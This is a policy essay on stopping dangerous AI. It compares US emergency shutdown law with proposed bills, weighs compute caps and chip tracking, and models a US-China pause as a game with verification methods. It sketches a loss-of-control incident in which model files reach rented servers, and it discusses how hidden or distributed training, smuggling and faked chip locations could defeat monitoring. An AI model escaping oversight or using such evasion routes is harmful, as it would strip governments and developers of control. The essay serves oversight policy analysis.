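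| Time | Present law | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | The managers decide whether to stop. The evaluator may have no legal duty to tell the government. | Government evaluators inside the company examine the same logs and alert the Commerce Department. |
| 6–24 hours | The company must tell a California authority only if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. | The commerce secretary orders the company to stop the model if the danger seems serious and immediate. |
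| 24–48 hours | If officials hear of the incident, they can press the company to stop. The FBI can seek a warrant for the rented servers if it suspects a crime. | The company stops the model and asks a court to suspend the order. The FBI traces the files. |
| 48–72 hours | Commerce can restrict foreigners' access to the model, as it did in June. The company can keep running it with American staff. | Officials decide whether to keep the order in place, and a judge may begin to review it. |

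Under current law, the outcome depends mostly on the managers. They may well do the right thing, and some companies have their own rules about when to pause. But if the managers believe the evaluator is wrong, 72 hours can pass without any official learning of the report. Starting in January, New York's deadline would fall at about the time the example ends. If the files had gone to a server in China, American officials would also need the Chinese government's help, perhaps through the two countries' new channel for AI incidents.

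The SAFE AI draft would work less well at first than it appears to in the table. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the secretary might be able to stop a model but have no government evaluator in the company to say when to do so. Congress could fix this with a simple requirement that companies and their outside evaluators report a suspected loss of control to the Commerce Department within hours, starting on the day the law takes effect.

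The evaluator might also be wrong. A false alarm about an unreleased model would delay the company's research by a few days. If hospitals and banks depended on the model, shutting it down by mistake could hurt many people, so it would make sense to require less evidence for stopping a model that only the company uses.

### Safeguards against abuse

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because each president had renewed it. An official who could stop any AI model could also threaten a shutdown to punish a company, or to make it change its model's answers to voters.

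The June export controls show why companies might worry. The Commerce Department gave a security reason and lifted the controls within weeks. But the company affected was Anthropic, and Basu calls its chief executive a "MAGA bogeyman". Even if the decision was sound, a company in that position would want an independent judge to see the evidence.

Regulators in other industries can stop an activity first and hear objections soon afterwards. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been hurt. The plant stayed closed for about two years. In aviation, an airline that loses its certificate in an emergency has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency exists. The board has five days to decide that question and 60 days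 to rule on the whole case.

A law on AI shutdowns could let an official issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it. The official would have to state the danger in writing, name the systems that must stop and explain why a milder step would not be enough. The judge could examine secret evidence in private, and Congress would receive a report on every order. If an order turned out to have no reasonable basis, the government would compensate the affected company.

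The bills contain only parts of this. The Kill Switch Act would start with milder steps, but it requires the secretary only to consult two other officials, so the secretary could act over their objections. Requiring one of them to agree would be a stronger check and might add only an hour. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as "targeted", but they do not say how soon a court would hear a company's appeal.

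Officials can also abuse such a power by refusing to use it. A commerce secretary who wanted American companies to win the race with China, or who believed that companies should police themselves, might ignore an evaluator's report. The danger is greater if only one department can act, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that this would be the case under Anthropic's draft. A law could require the secretary to answer every report of a serious loss of control within 24 hours and to explain any refusal in writing. It could also require that each report go to congressional leaders of both parties, and let a state's attorney general ask a federal judge for a temporary order if the secretary refused or did not answer in time.

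## Whether limits on computing power would still work

An order to stop a training run works only if officials can find the computers running it. For now they usually can, because frontier training takes a huge number of specialised chips, most of them in very large buildings. That is why most plans for a pause or a halt limit computing power. But chips spread and training methods improve, so a limit that would work this year may not work in five years.

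### Why chips are the usual target

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Only a few factories make the best ones, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-speed memory and the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a rival supply is unlikely to appear suddenly.

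Large data centres are hard to hide because of their physical size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Limiting computing power would remove one of the main causes of AI progress. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. A regulator can also estimate a run's size in advance, but not the finished model's abilities.

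### How a limit would operate

A working limit needs a threshold, a register of chips, monitored data centres and some way to check what the chips are doing.

Some laws already set computing thresholds, but crossing one only triggers legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. To enforce a ban like the one in MIRI's draft, which starts at 10^24, officials would need to know where the chips are. Owners would have to register their chips, officials could check the register against sales records, and inspectors would monitor the registered sites.

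The hardest part is telling training from ordinary use, since the same chips do both. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, while a model answering users mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could therefore restrict the traffic between machines. They could also rerun a sample of users' queries to confirm that the approved model had produced the answers.

It is uncertain how well this would work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training, but that stricter versions could probably buy at least a year. Its author at first doubted that anyone could build those versions at short notice, but later came to think it feasible. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* is more optimistic, estimating that restricting traffic would make hidden training 1,000 to 10,000 times less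 efficient. It also says the method is ready to use, but the company is promoting its own product. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes the whole field as recent. If every check failed, inspectors could still confirm that chips had no power, though cutting the power would also stop the chips' useful work.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combined many of these ideas in a design for a "Compute Pause Button", first published in June 2025. The button is a metaphor for three sets of tools:

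- **Hardware.** Chips would stop after a set number of operations, run only approved models, or need a licence that expired unless a regulator renewed it.
- **Tracing.** A global register would record who held each chip, and sellers would check buyers' identities.
- **Law.** Governments would control exports and limit how many chips factories could make.

The design works a little like income tax, where legislators decide what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheats. An expiring licence resembles withholding because it would stop an illegal training run without anyone having to catch it. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the tools, particularly the hardware, are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable government. Nobody could use such controls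 to stop training today, but registers and identity checks don't require new chips.

### Barnett's argument that the option can expire

Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement. In August 2026 he examined whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups, and judges how easily people could reverse each one.

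| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked hardware | Tampering that defeats chip monitoring | Existing chips that officials can't find; new production they can't follow | |
| Thresholds that lose their force | | Training spread over many sites; failed restrictions on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer running times |
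| Dangerous models that already exist | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. The pattern makes sense, though, because a government can change its policy and, with enough effort, collect hardware, but it can't make people forget a method or prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file.

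### Untracked hardware

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few records. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA's AI chips to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at MIRI's 2025 figure of roughly $31,000 each. If those chips were in one place, they could perform 10^24 operations in under four hours. The charge is still an allegation, and the chips may have gone to many different buyers.

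Chips also spread through legal sales. Barnett cites a Reuters report that in May the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a newer NVIDIA chip. Legal exports at least leave records, but governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban, or refuse to declare the ones in military data centres.

The number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s. If officials found 99% of it, 157,000 would still be missing, about half as many as in the largest data centre at the time. That many would be hard to hide in one building. Scattering them would make them less useful but much harder to find.

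### Thresholds that lose their force

Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, which is 1/27 as many (3 × 3 × 3). If it falls 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, the model would take about 4.6 × 10^18, or 1/216,000 as many.

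A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models every year. After three years at the slower rate, a cap of 10^24 operations would allow a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations with today's methods, which is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At the faster rate, the cap would allow the equivalent of 2 × 10^29 operations, more than 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

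Small clusters become more useful in the same way. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered would still need about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, but their owner could use far fewer operations to train a model that takes 10^24 today. The table shows how long that training would take on the 16 chips.

| Training starts | 1.5-fold fall each year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
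|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| After 1 year | 16 months | 8 months | 10 weeks | 12 days |
| After 2 years | 11 months | 12 weeks | 7 days | 5 hours |
| After 3 years | 7 months | 27 days | 18 hours | 5 minutes |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that the computing power needed to train a given model would fall 1.5-fold a year if governments restricted research as MIRI proposes. If so, those restrictions would matter more than the exact cap. A model like GPT-5 would fit under a cap of 10^24 operations after about ten years at that rate, but after less than four years at 3-fold and one year at 60-fold.

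The best-known estimate, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other sources that put the yearly fall at about three- or fourfold, and *From AGI to ASI* cites a newer estimate of about sixfold.

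The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of its results was 60-fold, and the median was 16-fold. Its author, Aaron Scher, expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. So 60-fold is possible but well above both central guesses.

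All these estimates are weak. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so some of the trends are based on only a few models. Newer models may also do well on the tests partly because their developers trained them for those tests.

The past rate may not continue under a cap either. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement came from better data, including text produced by more capable models, and from a few methods that help most in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that gains from these methods would eventually stall if runs stopped growing, although researchers might then find better ways to use small runs. Under a cap, developers could not legally train stronger models to produce better data, but they could still use existing models to train smaller ones. They would probably keep matching today's best models with less and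 less hardware, but find it much harder to surpass them. However, most of the data on past progress predate the acceleration that AI companies reported in 2026. If AI does the research, progress could be faster than even the faster columns of the table show.

Developers can also divide a large training run among many sites, each with a cluster too small to need registration. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that a determined developer would need about $1.6 million of hardware to exceed the cap in MIRI's draft this way, $31 million to pass the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion to pass California's. It is somewhat reassuring that this evasion, though cheap near MIRI's low cap, is very expensive at the frontier.

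The estimates allow up to two years for training, and the larger models would be considerably worse than ones trained in a single data centre with the same number of operations. The estimates also extrapolate a long way, because the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Rahman thinks the basic finding is solid but the figures above 10^26 are very uncertain.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a single developer connecting several of its own clusters from many volunteers pooling their computers, two cases that people often confuse. Either could make training harder to detect and shut down. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest volunteer runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models. Their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so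 they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade, though a government training a model in secret wouldn't need volunteers.

Rahman's main remedies are a chip register, limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary detective work. A register is especially useful because a training run spread across many sites needs more chips than one at a single site to produce the same model.

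A cap on the computing power used to train a model doesn't cover what the model uses afterwards. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes four changes in the dominant approach to language models within eight years, the latest being a shift to models that reason at length and use tools. Such models often give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer could train a model under the cap and make up for some of its weakness by running it longer. Barnett notes that this might not defeat a limit, because a model that became dangerous only with enormous running time would still need a large, monitored data centre.

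### Dangerous models that already exist

Limiting training is much easier than limiting use, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte. MIRI's draft would leave unregistered a cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, so one of these models could just fit on it. To stop people from using a dangerous model of that size, governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

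Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. A model's weights are ordinary files. Developers save many versions during training and store them on different machines, and an employee could have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Watching someone wipe a disk doesn't show an inspector that no other copy exists. A country that had deleted every copy would have as much trouble convincing its rivals as one that had kept a copy.

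Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. In August he assumed that existing models fell outside this definition, so a halt could leave them running. That assumption has become harder to defend since November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. If models like Anthropic's count as dangerous, part of the window he describes has already closed, and a halt would have to restrict how companies use existing models.

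### When restraint becomes politically harder

People may also come to rely on AI so much that they would not consider restricting it. Investors have funded data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and armies and hospitals may adapt to each new model. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but considers company influence reversible. The November midterms give some support to the view that company influence can be reversed, since many of the candidates the industry funded lost.

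Barnett also worries about power spreading beyond the United States and China, because more governments would then have to agree. A war between the two countries would make even basic talks impossible. He classifies a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, since leaders can change their minds, as American and Soviet leaders did about nuclear sites. But accepting inspections later would not bring back untracked chips or delete a released model, so even a temporary refusal can cause irreversible technical problems.

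### Are such limits too crude or too intrusive?

The most common technical objection is that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A small model trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon, while a much larger one might only forecast the weather. President Biden's 2023 order addressed this by setting its reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

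Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that computing power is an indirect measure, but they prefer it to tests of dangerous abilities because a test can only detect dangers that someone has thought of. They would use broad tests to adjust the computing threshold, lowering it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing power. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Regular revision would correct for better algorithms, but each lower threshold would put more people under supervision.

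Eventually the threshold would be too low to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (*Is a pause enforceable?*, 2026) suggest that every policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can't catch violations. Barnett thinks a limit on computing power would probably have failed by the time a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

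Tracking would cause problems well before that. A chip that works only while it reports its location could reveal where a company or an army keeps its computers. If it also needed a foreign regulator's licence, that regulator could switch it off in a trade dispute. Barnett proposes that governments discourage chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from cloud companies instead. This would keep chips in fewer places, but it would make universities and start-ups more dependent on some of the largest companies in the industry.

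### What it costs to keep the option

Barnett recommends five preparatory steps: track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and start exchanging information with China. None of these would stop a training run or switch off a model. He calls their costs "relatively small" but gives no figure.

A rough calculation supports him. At $1,000 each, which is probably an overestimate, registering and locating the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts would cost about $16 billion. That is less than 2% of the $1 trillion or more in output that might be lost in a one-year halt. The calculation leaves out research on monitoring and the sales that chip companies would lose to stricter export controls, which they would fight. But even a total several times larger would be small compared with the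 cost of a halt.

A later agreement would also be more stable if monitoring were already cheap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both keep acquiring chips, so cheating would let either advance faster as the pause went on. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. In the main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and growth rates for illustration, so these figures are much less precise than they look. But the model gives a good reason to develop monitoring early and to limit chip production during a pause.

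Barnett's recommended steps would give governments longer to restrain AI, but not indefinitely, and how much longer depends on the speed of research. The steps deal mainly with hardware and politics, while algorithmic progress, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, would continue. Officials might learn of a dangerous model from reports on what models can do, but the reports would not prevent a company from training it. Barnett's claim that his recommendations would enable governments to restrain AI later is therefore too strong.

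### Measuring how much time is left

Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. That is sensible, but on its own it would justify the same urgency in any year. Governments could do better by estimating three quantities. Call the computing power needed to train a dangerous model today *D*, the largest training run that someone could hide *H*, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed *r*. Then, if hidden runs don't get any larger:

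years left = log(*D* ÷ *H*) ÷ log(*r*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, and one with 16 could perform about 5 × 10^23. For each of these sizes, the table shows how long a limit would last if officials could find every larger site and nobody combined several small ones.

| Yearly fall (*r*) | Officials find sites above 1,000 H100s | Officials find sites above 16 H100s |
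|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.5 years | 19 years |
| 3-fold | 3.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 1.9 years |

Better tracking roughly doubles the time in every row. It adds nearly four years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, but only about one year if it falls 60-fold. Training across several sites and smuggling would shorten all of these times.

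Governments could measure *r* by paying an independent laboratory to train small models every few months with the best known methods. Each time, the laboratory would record the least computing power needed to reach the same score on a fixed set of unpublished tests. This would avoid much of the guesswork in present estimates, though it would miss methods that companies kept secret.

Officials could estimate *H* with an exercise in which one team hides computing clusters of different sizes and another tries to find them. Comparing the number of chips factories have made with the number on the register would show how many chips are missing. A similar exercise inside a monitored data centre would test whether inspectors could tell training from ordinary use.

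*D* is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has knowingly trained a catastrophically dangerous model. The closest substitute for measuring it directly is probably to test regularly how much each new model speeds up AI research, including open models small enough to run on 16 H100s. If one of those small open models could do most of the work of building a dangerous successor, a cap on training would no longer be enough, regardless of how many years the formula gave.

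## Whether the United States and China would both stop

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a limit on training would not last unless both countries kept to it. Each government might be able to enforce a stop at home but refuse because it feared the other would continue.

### The choice as a game

Suppose each country either stops developing frontier AI or races. Winning the race with AI under control is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and both stopping is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each country, whoever caused it. If both race, each is equally likely to win. For simplicity, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. These values are invented, and other values would change the thresholds below.

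A country that races alone at a 2% risk has a 98% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 100, so its average payoff is 7.8. The table gives the other results.

| What happens | Value to a country at 2% risk | Value at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival stops | 7.8 | −12 |
| It stops and its rival races | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both race | −2 | −20 |

At a 2% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −2, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies say they face.

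At a 20% risk, each country does best by copying its rival. If both have stopped, neither wants to start again, because winning the race would not protect it from its own AI. But if both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these values, the game becomes an assurance game when the risk rises above 1 in 11, about 9%.

Verification helps in both games, for different reasons. At a 2% risk, it has to deter cheating. If a country caught its rival cheating early enough to resume at once, the cheater would get −2 instead of 7.8, so a mutual stop would hold if the chance of detection were above about 80%. At a 5% risk, a 47% chance of detection would be enough. At a 20% risk, neither country wants to cheat on a rival that has stopped, so verification only has to reassure each that the other has stopped. Each should stop if it thinks the other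 is less than 60% likely to be racing in secret.

One reason the real contest is harder is that American officials think losing would be a disaster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the 60% falls to 21%.

The United States is also ahead. If it expects to win four times out of five, an open race at a 2% risk is worth 3.9 to it, more than even a perfectly verified stop. Inspections therefore cannot make stopping the better choice for American leaders unless they put the risk above about 6% or lose confidence in their lead. Trump's position fits this. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The game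 also implies that China, as the follower, should be eager for a mutual stop, but its government has not asked for one.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They got further when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's foreign ministry (2026), in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

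The White House published almost the same words as China but called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

Berkowitz could not establish which incidents would justify using the channel, which some people have compared to the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that month that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott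 Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

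The Chinese state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by 杨 and 王 (2026), mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi calls for more coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

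Official accounts of such meetings are short, so the leaders may well have discussed more than China reported. But neither government can hold the other to a promise that only one of them has recorded. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### How Chinese officials describe the danger

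In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay had just described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so the ministry may have been objecting to how he portrayed China as much as to a slowdown.

Chinese official publications discuss loss of control. The government's AI safety framework, updated in September, lists it as a risk, according to an interview with the governance expert Nicolas Miailhe in The Paper's *AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办* (2026) ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), which warned that frontier models already show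 signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. It may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning is a small part of a long essay that never proposes slowing down. The essay blames export controls for the mistrust that blocks joint risk assessment, and suggests starting with less sensitive projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Such projects might build trust, but neither country would learn anything from them about the other's training runs.

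Chinese leaders may also worry more about other dangers. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If China's leaders share that view, they may be in the 2% version of the game, in which they would keep to a stop only if cheating was likely to be caught.

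### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo written before Trump's May visit to Beijing accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

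The accusations make it harder for the two countries to trust each other, but they also weaken the argument that an American pause would let China take the lead. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, a pause would leave Chinese companies with no newer American models to copy, and they would slow down too. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing.

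### How each side could check the other

The most detailed plans for checking compliance are designed for cases where a well-funded, skilled government is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into locating AI chips, checking that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirming that foreign evaluators are testing the real model. The table draws mainly on this paper.

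| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count declared chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Could start now | Misses undeclared chips |
| Chips report their own location | The same, with fewer visits | Needs chips that resist tampering better | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Owners log each chip's work and inspectors re-run samples | Known chips are not doing a large training run | Needs a data centre that both countries trust | Unchecked hours could add up to a secret run |
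| A secure processor monitors each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | One version could be ready to fit in under two years | A government may find a way to tamper with it |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of cheating | Strong precedent | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Undeclared sites | In use | Small, scattered sites are hard to find |

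Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although they say the vast majority of verification methods need years of research. Access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a country that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres has less need for tamper-proof chips. If the United States and China want an agreement sooner, they will have to grant more access.

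The estimates therefore assume strong political will, something like what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within ten weeks, Congress created a new agency to screen air passengers, and within another year federal staff were working at more than 400 airports. Nothing in the talks between the United States and China so far suggests similar urgency.

Several imperfect methods might together be good enough. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a secret training run, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time, which is above the 80% needed at a 2% risk. In practice the failures would be related, because a government that hid a site from satellites would also keep it off the register and staff it with people it trusted. Detection also has to come early, because catching a government after it has finished its model would not restore the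 balance between the two countries.

Testing each other's models raises a different problem, because neither country wants to reveal how its models work. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure areas inside chips that would run only code both sides approved and would keep each side's data hidden from the other. Basic versions are nearly ready, but a determined government could probably break into today's chips. Even with secure hardware, the tests might miss a dangerous ability.

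### What the nuclear treaties show

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The 1991 START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's nuclear missile bases. Its successor New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile. They carried out 328 inspections in total. The two countries did not trust each other, but each opened its own bases because it wanted to limit the other's weapons.

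The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and, as relations worsened, never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

China has never accepted inspections like these for its nuclear forces, though it has long admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2024, China broke off arms-control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump again in Shenzhen, so a dispute unrelated to AI could interrupt the AI talks too.

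AI chips resemble missiles in that inspectors can count them and few factories can make the best ones. But unlike missiles, chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes, and AI models can be copied like any other file. Inspectors at an AI company might also learn the methods its business depends on, whereas inspectors at a missile base learned nothing they could sell to a competitor.

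Cheating may matter more in an AI agreement than in nuclear arms control. When each side had thousands of nuclear warheads, hiding ten more would have changed little. If a single training run could produce superintelligence, failing to detect one secret run would be enough to defeat the agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think threats could restrain both countries without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage its project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try to dominate the others.

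A country can threaten sabotage without its rival's consent, which is an advantage over an agreement. But in the game above, at a 2% risk, sabotage that only returned a country to where it started would not deter it from racing, because it would gain if the sabotage failed and lose nothing if it worked. To deter racing, the sabotage would have to leave the country worse off than when it started, which makes war more likely.

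Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it needs much clearer red lines. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under the proposal, it would have to attack first, based on its best guess about a rival's unreleased software. It might act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary research project if it acted early.

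The threat of sabotage also gives both countries reasons to hide their progress and to scatter or bury their data centres, which would make inspections harder if they later wanted an agreement. Sabotage is more plausible as a penalty for breaking a treaty, as in MIRI's draft, because inspectors could then supply some of the evidence of a violation and both countries would already have agreed on what was prohibited.

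### Signs that an agreement is becoming possible

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Another promise to keep AI under human control would mean little, because it costs neither country anything. The following steps would mean more, and the later ones would be harder to take:

1. Both governments publish the same definition of a serious AI incident, name the offices that will answer an alert, and test the channel with a drill.
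2. Both publish the same text on military AI.
3. Xi himself describes loss of control as a threat to human survival, and an American president says that winning the race would not protect the winner.
4. Each country lets the other's inspectors into one large data centre to try out the methods.
5. They exchange counts of their AI chips, which each can compare with its own intelligence.
6. Each postpones one large training run and lets the other confirm it.

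The first step could take weeks and wouldn't require anyone to slow down. Miailhe also sees monitoring and responding to incidents as the practical place to start. He thinks the two countries should first aim for shared red lines on loss of control and malicious use, and gradually bring in other countries.

The trial inspections would be the most informative. Each country could secretly run a forbidden type of job in its own data centre and see whether the visiting inspectors noticed. Both governments could then compare the measured detection rate with the 80% in the game, or with the rate their own estimate of the risk implies. If inspectors caught only a third of the forbidden jobs, an agreement would have to wait for better methods or for leaders who thought the danger was much greater.
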